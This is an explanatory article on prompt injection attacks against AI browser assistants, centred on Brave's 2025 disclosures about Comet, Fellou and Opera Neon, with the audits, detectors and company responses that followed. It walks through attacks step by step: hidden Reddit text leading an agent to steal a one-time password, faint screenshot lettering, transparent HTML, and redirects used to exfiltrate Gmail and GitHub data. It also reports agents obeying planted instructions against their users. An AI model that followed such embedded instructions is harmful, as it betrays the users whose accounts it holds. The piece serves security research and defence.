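# Brave's October 2025 disclosure of prompt injection attacks on AI browsers

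## AI browsers, prompt injection and Brave's first warning

On 21 October 2025 the browser company Brave published *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of its security staff. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that text on a web page could take over the AI assistants in two rival browsers, Fellou and Perplexity's Comet. Ten days later Brave added a third case, Opera Neon, which it had held back at Opera's request, to its series *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing* (2025). All three attacks were proofs of concept, and the researchers did not use them against real victims.

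In tests before Comet's launch, a security firm had made the browser's assistant act against the user. Chaikin and Sahib had published a first attack on Comet in August.

### What an agentic browser does

An agentic browser has an AI assistant that can open and read web pages, click and type for the user. If told to book a flight, it can search for one, fill in the passenger form and pay. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads text or images and produces the assistant's answers and actions.

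The AI search company Perplexity launched its Comet browser on 9 July 2025. PPC Land (2025) reported that Comet went first to subscribers paying $200 a month and to some people on a waiting list, and that it runs on Chromium, the open-source code that Google Chrome is built on. Comet was broadly released for Mac and Windows in October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025).

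The model in such a browser interacts with a page only through the harness, a layer of ordinary code around the model. As Iqbal (2026) describes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, the harness usually turns the page into text, a screenshot or both, and sends that to the model. In the text version, each element has an identifier. The model replies with an action, such as a click on element 1582, and the harness performs it. With a screenshot, the model works out the coordinates instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) that agentic browsers also keep a running history of the user's instructions, what the agent saw and how it responded. Material from one page can therefore still be available to the model after it has moved to another.

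Much of the risk comes from logged-in sessions. When a user signs in to an email or bank account, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to identify the user. Whoever controls the browser can then act as the user on every site with an open session, without retyping a password. This access is a large part of an assistant's appeal. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the extension reads, types, clicks and fills in forms "using your existing logins", which lets it work in internal dashboards and vendor portals that offer it no other connection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of the company's agentic browser to keep the agent logged out whenever a task does not need their accounts.

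Products differ in how often they ask the user for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, puts Comet at the highest level of autonomy it records. Comet continues on its own once the user has started a task, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent pauses for approval before sensitive operations.

### Indirect prompt injection

The prompt is everything the model reads before it responds. If a user asks for a summary of a page, the prompt contains both that request and the page's text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, describes trusted instructions and untrusted content as joined "into the same stream of tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Nothing in the stream reliably marks which part has the user's authority. A developer can put labels around the page's text, but an attacker can write labels too,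 because they are also just text.

An indirect prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. The attacker needs no direct access to the AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that makes a recruiter's software approve it for interview. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept, and a browser was among its first targets. It showed that text on a page, invisible to the reader, could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge. The sidebar read and summarised pages, and an attacker can do far more with an assistant that can also click and type.

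David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, and a well-built query keeps them separate. A language model makes no such distinction, since it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated, and OpenAI likewise calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

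Training and filtering lower the odds that an attack succeeds. In tests from August 2025 that Willison quotes, 23.6% of attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. A year later, Anthropic reported that in a newer test with stronger attacks and all safeguards running, none succeeded against its models Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Those are a company's figures for its own product. For Comet, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published safety evaluation, although Perplexity had released research on defending against prompt injection.

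### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browser makers dealt with a related danger long before AI assistants. A user may be signed in to a bank in one window while reading an untrusted site in another, and the untrusted site must not be able to see what is in the bank's window. Browser makers responded with the same-origin policy, which Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy* traces to Netscape Navigator 2.0, a browser of the mid-1990s. The policy stops a script (a small program that a page runs in the browser) from reading data that belongs to another origin. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, it is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

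An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port that identifies where a web page comes from. The scheme is the protocol, usually http or https. The host name is the name of the site's server, and the port is a number that the browser normally fills in by itself, 80 for http and 443 for https. Wang and colleagues give a worked example. The addresses `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html` and `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` share an origin, because only the file differs. Neither of the following matches them:

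- `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html`, which has a different scheme and port
- `http://example.com/dir/page.html`, which has a different host name

The rule applies to scripts, not to users. Wang and colleagues point out that a user who copies a line from one site and pastes it into another doesn't violate it, because the user has chosen to move the data. Chaikin and Sahib argue that an assistant following an attacker's instructions can move data across origins without the user choosing to.

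### The audit before Comet's launch

Perplexity had evidence of the danger before it released Comet. It hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser's assistant, and in an April 2025 audit the firm's engineers used the assistant to extract private email from Gmail. Trail of Bits published the findings in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* only in February 2026, after Brave had issued its warnings.

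The engineers began with a map of where data could travel. On one side was the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and on the other were Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history connected the two, and an attacker who could direct those tools had a route to private data. The engineers then wrote web pages that would use these routes as soon as a user asked for a summary. They relied on four techniques, often in combination:

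- instructions that posed as necessary steps in summarising the page
- a fake security measure, such as a CAPTCHA, the kind of test that websites use to tell people from programs
- text formatted to look like system instructions, the standing orders that a developer gives the model
- text formatted to look like a message from the user

In one exploit, the page appeared to come in several fragments that the agent had to fetch and join. The address of the first fragment redirected to Gmail. The agent collected the email as if it were part of the article, then opened a final address containing that text, which sent it to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this kind of data theft exfiltration. Another exploit used two pages. The first contained a forged user message that sent the agent to the second page and gave it permission to share personal data there. Instructions on the second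 page then relied on that permission to make the agent collect the email.

The model detected the attack inconsistently. One version of the fragments exploit included a forged warning that the agent risked being shut down for poor performance, and the engineers' first draft contained accidental spelling mistakes. The attack worked with those mistakes, but when the engineers corrected them, the agent treated the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A defence that relies on the model to detect suspicious content can evidently fail because of details that few testers would think to vary.

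Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity may have fixed the particular exploits, but whatever it changed did not prevent similar attacks. On 25 July, sixteen days after the launch, Brave reported one that began with the same request for a summary and also accessed Gmail.

### Brave's August 2025 disclosure

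Brave makes a browser that blocks advertisements by default and has, by its own count, more than 100 million users. It competes with Perplexity, and in the summer of 2025 it was building an agent into Leo, its browser's AI assistant. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, discloses this and says they found the flaw while comparing Brave's work with existing products, including Comet and an agent called Nanobrowser. Willison thought Brave was open to the same criticism it was making, and strongly expected that nobody could build such an agent safely. Because Brave gains when a rival looks unsafe, the Trail of Bits audit is a valuable check. Perplexity paid for it, and the auditors reached much the same diagnosis, that the assistant failed to treat outside content as untrusted.

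Brave released its own AI browsing agent to testers in December 2025 (Privacy Guides, *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature*, 2025). By May 2026, early testing was open in all release channels. The agent runs in a separate profile without the user's cookies and logins. Brave still calls agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" and warns testers that its safeguards do not remove the risk of prompt injection.

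The attack that Chaikin and Sahib published on 20 August 2025 starts with a comment on the discussion site Reddit:

1. The attacker posts a comment that contains instructions and hides them behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A Comet user opens the thread and clicks the button that summarises the current page. Comet passes the hidden text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request.
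3. Following the instructions, the assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
4. The assistant goes to Perplexity's site at a slightly altered address, with a dot after "perplexity.ai", and starts a login with that email address. Perplexity sends a one-time password to the user's inbox.
5. The assistant opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
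6. The assistant posts the email address and the one-time password as a reply to the original Reddit comment. The attacker reads them there and can take over the Perplexity account.

A browser treats "perplexity.ai.", with the extra dot, and "perplexity.ai" as different host names, so the user's existing session does not carry over to the dotted address. The site therefore starts a new login and sends out a password, which the attacker can then steal.

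The user does nothing after asking for the summary. The attacker needs only to be able to post a comment, and doesn't control Reddit, Perplexity or Gmail. The assistant could read the account page and the inbox because it opened them as the user would, but a script on the Reddit page could not have read them, since both belong to other origins.

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four remedies. A browser should keep the user's instructions separate from page content when it sends them to the model, check the model's proposed actions against what the user asked for, require confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and isolate agentic browsing from everyday browsing. Willison replied to the first, "If only it were that easy!", because nobody had yet shown a convincing way to make a model respect the separation. The objection is fair, but Chaikin and Sahib did not rely on separation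 alone. They add that once a model has received both the request and the page, its output must be treated as potentially unsafe. Requiring confirmation before posting to Reddit could have interrupted their attack even if the model was completely deceived.

Brave followed coordinated disclosure, which it calls responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately to the maker and allow time for a fix before publishing. Chaikin and Sahib say they found and reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and put in a first fix. The researchers retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent further details. On 11 August they gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and a final test on 13 August suggested that the patch was working. They published on 20 August, 26 days after the report.

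Further testing showed that the patch was incomplete. Chaikin and Sahib added a note to the post saying that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here" and that they had reported it again. The note is undated, but Willison referred to it on 25 August, so the researchers had found the flaw in the patch within five days of the post's publication.

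## How the attacks on Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon worked

Chaikin and Sahib break each attack into four steps. In the setup, the attacker places instructions in web content. The trigger is the user action that brings the assistant to that content. In the injection, the browser passes the attacker's text to the model along with the user's request. The exploit is what the assistant then does. The exploits closely resemble the one in the August attack on Comet, which began with a Reddit comment. The setups and triggers vary more, and they determine which defences could have helped.

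### Comet: faint text in a screenshot

Comet users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. In their demonstration, the researchers wrote instructions in faint light blue letters on the yellow background of an image showing a wall with weathered shutters. Taking a screenshot of the page and asking who the author was triggered the attack.

In the injection step, Comet extracted the faint text and gave it to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into text, but they could not confirm this because Comet is not open source. Whether Comet used OCR matters for defence, because a filter could inspect the OCR text before the model reads it. If the model takes in the image directly, there is no extracted text to filter.

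The exploit stole the user's email address. The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page, found the email address, and then opened a link to the attacker's site that contained it, which sent it to the attacker's server. Unlike the August attack, the demonstration did not steal a one-time password.

A filter that inspects a page's text misses this attack because the instructions are inside an image. The page's HTML, the code that describes its content and layout, only points to the image file, where the letters are stored as coloured dots. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most defences against prompt injection assume access to HTML or similar text, which an agent working from screenshots does not use.

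Some models are also worse at spotting injections in screenshots than in text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Perplexity and two universities, tested whether models could tell if a page contained an injection when they saw it as text or as a screenshot. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.43 on its best text format and 37.53 on screenshots. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.90 to 64.81, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 83.23 to 78.70. A small detector that Perplexity trained for screenshots reached 93.32, so training can overcome much of the difficulty. Few of the benchmark's injections were hidden text, so the detector may not do as well on faint lettering.

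### Why people miss text that software can read

Guidelines for accessible websites measure how legible text is by its contrast with the background. W3C's *Technique G18* gives the formula:

`contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)`

L1 is the relative luminance (brightness) of the lighter colour and L2 is that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Identical colours have a ratio of 1, and black on white has a ratio of 21. The recommended minimum for normal text is 4.5.

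Brave did not publish the colours it used. A pale yellow background with the colour code #FFFF99 and pale blue letters with the code #CCFFFF can serve as an illustration. Luminance is a weighted sum of red, green and blue, `L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B`, after a conversion that adjusts for the way screens store colour:

- The yellow has full red and green, and its blue converts to about 0.319. Its luminance is 0.2126 + 0.7152 + 0.0230, or about 0.951.
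- The blue has full green and blue, and its red converts to about 0.604. Its luminance is 0.1284 + 0.7152 + 0.0722, or about 0.916.

The contrast ratio is therefore 1.001 / 0.966, or about 1.04. People rely mainly on differences in brightness to make out letters, so text in these colours almost disappears. The formula ignores hue, and a reader who looked closely might still notice a bluish tint. The title of Brave's post calls the injections "unseeable", but the body describes the text as "nearly-invisible".

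Software works with the stored colour values, where the gap is much larger. On a scale of 0 to 255, blue is 153 in the background and 255 in the letters, and red is 255 in the background and 204 in the letters. The biggest difference is in blue, which contributes least to perceived brightness.

Simple processing can make such text stand out. The detector that Du and colleagues built inverts every pixel with a grey value above 240 before it runs OCR. Under a common greyscale conversion, the illustrative yellow comes out at about 243 and the blue just under 240. The yellow background would turn dark, the blue letters would stay pale, and the contrast ratio would rise from 1.04 to about 16. Other pairs of pale colours might not fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Across eight types of attack, the complete detector had an F1 of 75 on the same 0 to 100 scale and took 1.81 seconds per page.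 A detector that used GPT-4o had an F1 of 71 and took 14.50 seconds per page.

### Fellou: visible text on a page

For the attack on Fellou, Chaikin and Sahib put their instructions on a web page in plainly visible text. The attack started when a user asked the assistant to open that page, without asking it to summarise the page or do anything else there. The researchers were surprised that this request alone made Fellou send the page's content to its model.

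In the injection step, the browser passed the user's request and the visible text to the assistant in a way that let the text override the request. In the exploit, the assistant opened the user's Gmail, read the title of a recent message, and sent the title to the attacker's site by opening a link that contained it.

In Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration, the assistant wrote in its on-screen working notes that the page had important instructions about summarising. It listed them as steps it needed to take, then went to Gmail. The user had not asked for a summary. The attacker's text also ruled out asking the user for confirmation. Willison considered this attack "even worse" than the one on Comet.

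Many news reports said both attacks used hidden text, but the Fellou attack used visible content. The summary at the top of Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* mentions only "hidden instructions", although the article's passage on Fellou correctly mentions visible content. The article also suggests that visiting a malicious site could be enough to trigger the attack without explicit interaction with the assistant. In Brave's demonstration, the user asked the assistant to go to the page.

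A browser can discard text that people cannot see, but discarding the visible text would remove the page's content. Users also cannot protect themselves by reading the page first if the assistant acts as soon as the page loads.

Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou "demonstrated some resistance to hidden instruction attacks", but they do not measure or explain this resistance. Fellou may have sent only visible text to the model, which would fit their description of the injection step.

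### Opera Neon: a transparent element

The third attack, described in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, hid instructions in the page's code. Chaikin and Sahib put them in a span, an HTML element that marks off a stretch of text, and set its opacity to zero. This makes the text invisible on screen but leaves it in the HTML. A request to summarise or analyse the page triggered the attack.

Neon then processed the page's entire HTML, including the transparent text, and did not treat it as untrusted when building the prompt. In the exploit, the assistant opened the user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to the attacker's server. The researchers warn that the same method could take credit card details from a user who is logged in to a bank, but they did not demonstrate this.

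Comet's attack text appeared only in the picture and Neon's only in the HTML, so a filter built for one would miss the other. Neon's was probably easier to filter, since a browser can check an element's opacity directly.

| Browser | What the user could see | What the user had to do | How the text reached the model | What the demonstration took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | An image with almost invisible lettering | Take a screenshot and ask a question about it | Text recognition from the image, possibly OCR | Email address from the Perplexity account page |
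| Fellou | The full instructions | Ask the assistant to open the page | Visible page text, sent when the page opened | Title of a recent Gmail message |
| Opera Neon | Nothing, because the text was transparent | Ask for a summary or analysis of the page | The page's full HTML | Email address from the Opera account page |

### The shared fault

Chaikin and Sahib trace the attacks to the same fault. The browsers did not clearly separate trusted user input from untrusted web content when they built the prompt, and let the assistant take powerful actions for the user.

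A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it while carrying out another task, so this ability does not make up for the missing boundary. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models tasks to carry out on pages that contained injections, and separately asked the same models whether those pages contained an attack. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it correctly flagged the page in the separate test.

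### Success rates and attacks on real websites

Brave showed that each of the three attacks could work but gave no success rates. The demonstrations also do not show how much depended on the exact wording. In the Trail of Bits audit of Comet, correcting a few spelling mistakes changed the outcome, which suggests that wording can matter a great deal. The attacks were proofs of concept, so they are not evidence that criminals were using these methods.

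The best public count of injections on real websites comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 typical phrases and then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two additional search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted them by aim, with some counted under more than one heading:

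| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to extract data were aimed at the AI system's standing instructions, and only four at other secrets, so data theft of the kind Brave demonstrated was almost absent. Many of the injections came from site owners trying to stop bots from copying their content.

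About 87% of the injections were invisible to users, mostly because they were in places browsers never display, such as the technical headers sent with a page. Among injections in a page's displayed content, low contrast was the most common way to hide text, with 2,397 cases. This count includes all text below the minimum contrast ratio of 4.5, and much of it may be easier to read than the text Brave used. Zero opacity, the method in the Neon attack, appeared only 20 times.

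Few of these injections worked when Khodayari and colleagues tried a sample of 100 on thirteen models. When asked to summarise a page, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the HTML that show the text was hidden. They did not test complete agents that could act on the instructions. Their search also missed text inside images, such as the text used in the Comet attack, and under-represented pages that require a login, so the true number of injections is probably higher.

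Google scanned the same public web archive, Common Crawl, and published similar findings in April 2026. According to SecurityWeek, it found pranks, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious attacks. It found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google left social media, where Brave's August attack began, for a separate study.

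Perplexity's benchmark is more worrying because it draws on pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Of its 38,675 attacked pages, Chen and colleagues classify 16,707 as attempts to trigger an unauthorised action and 6,887 as attempts to exfiltrate data. An older benchmark supplied 6,488 of the attacks, so at least 399 of the exfiltration attempts came from live pages. The team selected pages containing text aimed at redirecting an agent, but this doesn't establish who wrote the text or whether it ever succeeded. The numbers also can't be used to estimate how common attacks are, because the team started from pages that its detection tools had already marked as suspicious.

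Only 586 of these attacks were in hidden text. Most were in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts or shared documents, which makes visible instructions like those in the Fellou attack look more important than they do in the web-wide count. But part of this difference comes from the benchmark's design, because the team required every injection to appear in a screenshot and moved or removed those that did not.

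The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks across seven models. Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise each injection after every failure, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95.41% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. Brave's researchers could also revise their text until it worked, so their demonstrations are better evidence of what a persistent attacker could do than of what users were likely to encounter on the web.

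## How the disclosure was handled and what the companies did

Brave reported each flaw privately before publishing it, but the companies had very different amounts of time to respond. Chaikin and Sahib told Fellou about its flaw on 20 August 2025, the day they published their first attack on Comet. They reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and the next day gave notice that they would publish it. Opera received its report on 14 October, a week before the planned publication.

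| Company | Date of report | Date Brave published | Days between | Response in Brave's timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellou | 20 August | 21 October | 62 | None |
| Perplexity | 1 October | 21 October | 20 | None |
| Opera | 14 October | 31 October, planned for 21 October | 17, planned as 7 | Closed the report, reopened it and fixed the flaw |

Chaikin and Sahib do not explain why they chose 21 October. They planned to publish all three attacks that day, so the time each company had before publication seems to have depended on when they reported its flaw, not on how hard the flaw was to fix.

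Brave had some reason to move quickly with Perplexity. PPC Land reports that Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October, the day after Brave reported the flaw, so more people were about to be exposed. Perplexity had also known about this kind of attack since the Trail of Bits audit in April. But if Comet was still vulnerable on 21 October, Brave gave attackers a worked example to copy. Brave's August timeline lists an acknowledgement, a first fix and two rounds of retesting, but its October timeline lists none of these for Perplexity or Fellou. Willison noted that the post did not make clear whether either company had fixed its flaw.

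### Opera's rejected report and quick fix

Brave and Opera give slightly different accounts of how Opera first handled the report. According to Chaikin and Sahib, Opera closed it as "Not Applicable" on 17 October, then wrote on 20 October that it had done so by accident.

Opera published an account, *Prompt injection in Opera Neon*, on 23 October. Brave had reported the attack through Bugcrowd, a platform companies use to receive reports from outside researchers. Opera writes that the system rejected the report as a placeholder because it lacked detailed written steps for reproducing the attack, although it included a detailed proof of concept. Opera's staff found the report at about 11:30 UTC on 20 October, during a routine check of rejected reports.

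Nobody on Opera's team noticed the report for five and a half days. Opera fixed the flaw on 20 October, the day before Brave was due to publish. Opera describes the flaw as "quickly validated" and fixed the same day, which is true only if the count starts on 20 October.

Opera's staff asked Brave for a delay at 16:30 and had a fix in production by 22:17, less than eleven hours after finding the report. At 03:29 on 21 October, Brave's researchers confirmed that their attack no longer worked. Opera does not explain what it changed, though it was considering a better separation between the user's prompt and untrusted page content. Brave says only that the flaw "appears to be patched". The August patch for Comet had also passed a final test, but Brave later found it incomplete.

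### What a 10% success rate means

Opera rated the flaw "low-risk". Its staff reproduced the attack in only 10% of attempts, which Opera attributes to the randomness of AI models. A victim also had to visit a malicious page and then give a command that triggered the hidden instructions. Opera adds that Neon's built-in protections can contain such attacks, but doesn't name those protections.

The 10% figure is much less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

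`P = 1 - 0.9^n`

At a 10% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. An attacker who publishes a page doesn't need any particular visitor to fall victim. If 1,000 Neon users asked for a summary of the page, the attacker would get about 100 of their email addresses.

The rate is also uncertain because Opera does not give the number of attempts. One success in ten tries would fit a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. And an attacker can improve the text, which greatly raised success rates in tests by Chen and colleagues.

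Opera's point about reach is stronger, because Neon was still in early access and few people used it. The attack also needed a transparent HTML element, which a page's owner can add but someone posting a comment usually cannot. These limits made a low rating defensible for Neon in October 2025. The same flaw in a widely used browser would have deserved a higher rating, even at a 10% success rate.

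### Perplexity's statements

Perplexity's security team published *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet* on 22 October, the day after Brave's post. PPC Land quotes the team's admission that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". It also writes that Perplexity had not said publicly which vulnerabilities it had addressed. Neither PPC Land's article nor Brave's post mentions a fix for the screenshot flaw.

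Two other responses from Perplexity were about separate reports, not that flaw. The company's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" about the attack that Brave published in August. Perplexity also marked as "not applicable" some reports that the security firm LayerX had submitted on 27 and 28 August.

LayerX called its attack CometJacking. The attacker puts instructions for the assistant in a web link's parameters, which pass extra information to a site or program. When the user clicks the link, the assistant collects data from its memory or from connected services such as email. It then encodes the data in base64, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and sends it to the attacker. According to LayerX, Perplexity saw "no security impact".

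Perplexity did change its assessment of another report, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025). Published on 6 October, it showed that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links to fraudulent sites. ActiveFence writes in an update to the post that Perplexity reclassified the flaw as more serious after the disclosure. This gives some support for publishing findings that a company has dismissed.

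### Perplexity's BrowseSafe detectors

In November 2025 Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a model trained to detect prompt injections in web pages. TechDefused reports that the company described it as one layer of a broader defence, alongside limits on what the agent's tools may do by default and user confirmation for sensitive actions. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, who built the detector at Perplexity and Purdue University, describe how it fits into a browser agent:

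1. Developers mark every tool that can return outside content, such as web pages, emails or uploaded files. Each use of a marked tool triggers a check.
2. The system removes any summaries or notes written by AI and scans the raw content, because an injection may already have influenced the AI's version.
3. It splits long content into chunks, which the detector checks in parallel. If the detector flags one chunk, the system blocks the whole document.
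4. The system replaces the blocked content with a message explaining to the agent what happened. The message leaves out the details of the attack, so that the agent cannot fall for it while describing it.

Blocking a whole document because one chunk was flagged catches more attacks but increases false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, it would block `1 - 0.99^10`, or nearly 10%, of harmless documents with ten chunks.

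Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 3,680 pages, some with injections and some without. It caught 84.1% of the attacks, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained one. Its F1 score was 90.4, compared with 86.3 for the best setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It took less than a second per page, while the Sonnet models took between 23 and 36 seconds, a difference that matters because an agent may read dozens of pages during a task. The detector still missed about one attack in six, so it cannot protect an account by itself.

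BrowseSafe would also have been a poor defense against the attacks Brave had just published. It does not handle malicious images, so the screenshot attack was outside its scope. Visible instructions, as in the Fellou attack, were among the hardest to detect. Zhang and colleagues compared more than twenty models using balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on attacked and clean pages. The models averaged 91.6% when the attack was in a hidden form field and about 75% when it was in an ordinary paragraph. A version of BrowseSafe trained without examples of certain placements had an F1 of 78.8 on them, which suggests that attackers could gain a lot by finding a new place to put their text.

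eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* quotes Eliran Suisa of the security firm Lasso, whose team got 36% of its attacks past BrowseSafe "in hours using standard techniques". The detector missed 16% of attacks in Perplexity's own test, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Lasso chose its own attacks. The article adds that Comet already uses BrowseSafe.

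Perplexity's October 2026 benchmark, BrowseSafe++, came with two new detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Chen and colleagues trained them on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. This prevents a detector from simply learning which topics or layouts are common on attacked pages. The results for the new detectors and for GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models on text, were:

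| Detector and type of input | F1 | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New text detector, HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% |
| New text detector, Markdown (a simplified text format) | 93.26 | 7.40% |
| New screenshot detector | 93.32 | 6.08% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 91.55 | 14.32% |

The text detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, while the frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. False alarms remain a practical problem. At a rate of 6.08%, an agent that looked at 50 harmless screenshots during a long task would set off the detector about three times on average.

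The screenshot detector addresses the type of input Brave exploited, but it appeared a year after Brave's report. It is evidence that Perplexity took the general problem seriously, but it does not show whether or when the company fixed the specific flaw.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on 21 October, the same day as Brave's post. The next day, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a long post on X (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Two of the leading companies in the market had conceded within a day of Brave's disclosure that the problem was unsolved.

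Stuckey listed several defences. OpenAI had trained the model with rewards for ignoring malicious instructions, and had built systems to detect attacks and block new campaigns quickly. Users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts. A feature called Watch Mode was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user moved away from the tab.

Willison praised the logged-out mode but doubted that filters and training could stop a determined attacker, arguing that in security "99% is a failing grade". He tried Atlas on the code-hosting site GitHub and on an online bank. Watch Mode did not appear on either site, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

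On a personal website, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib writes that OpenAI "implemented several of our security recommendations" in Atlas, but does not list them. Atlas's safeguards partly overlap with the four remedies that Brave proposed in August. The browser asks for confirmation before steps such as sending an email, and its logged-out mode limits what an agent can reach. However, Willison points out that ChatGPT's agent, released in July, already offered something similar to the logged-out mode. The overlap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI made these choices because of Brave's advice.

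In December, OpenAI described a way of finding new attacks before outsiders do. It trained a language model to write injections, test them in a simulator that shows how the browser agent would reason and act, and revise them before trying again. One attack it found used a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

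### LayerX's test of six AI browsing tools

LayerX later tested one attack on six tools, including Comet, Fellou and Atlas, and found that all of them leaked data. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the attack, which LayerX named BioShocking after a video game whose hero accepts a false reality.

The agent opened a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After solving it, the agent received an instruction to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's GitHub repository, where the agent copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. Trail of Bits had used a similar redirect to reach Gmail in its audit of Comet. None of the six agents treated the theft as a violation of its rules.

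Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, mentions saved passwords and session cookies as possible targets. The demonstration targeted only credentials in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared. LayerX argues that a real attacker could redirect the agent to any site where the user was logged in.

The outcomes below are those that LayerX reported:

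| Tool | Date of report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Perplexity closed the report without a fix |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | OpenAI fixed the flaw |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic tried a fix, which failed |

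LayerX's report reached Perplexity one day before Brave published the screenshot attack. Perplexity then had about eight months to act on the report before Mascellino's article appeared on 24 June 2026, compared with the 20 days Brave had allowed for the screenshot flaw. Fellou had nearly eight months to act on LayerX's report, compared with 62 days from Brave. If LayerX's account is right, lack of time does not explain why neither company fixed the problems LayerX reported. A longer deadline from Brave might still have helped Perplexity with the screenshot flaw, which was a different problem.

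## Do AI agents defeat the rules that keep websites apart?

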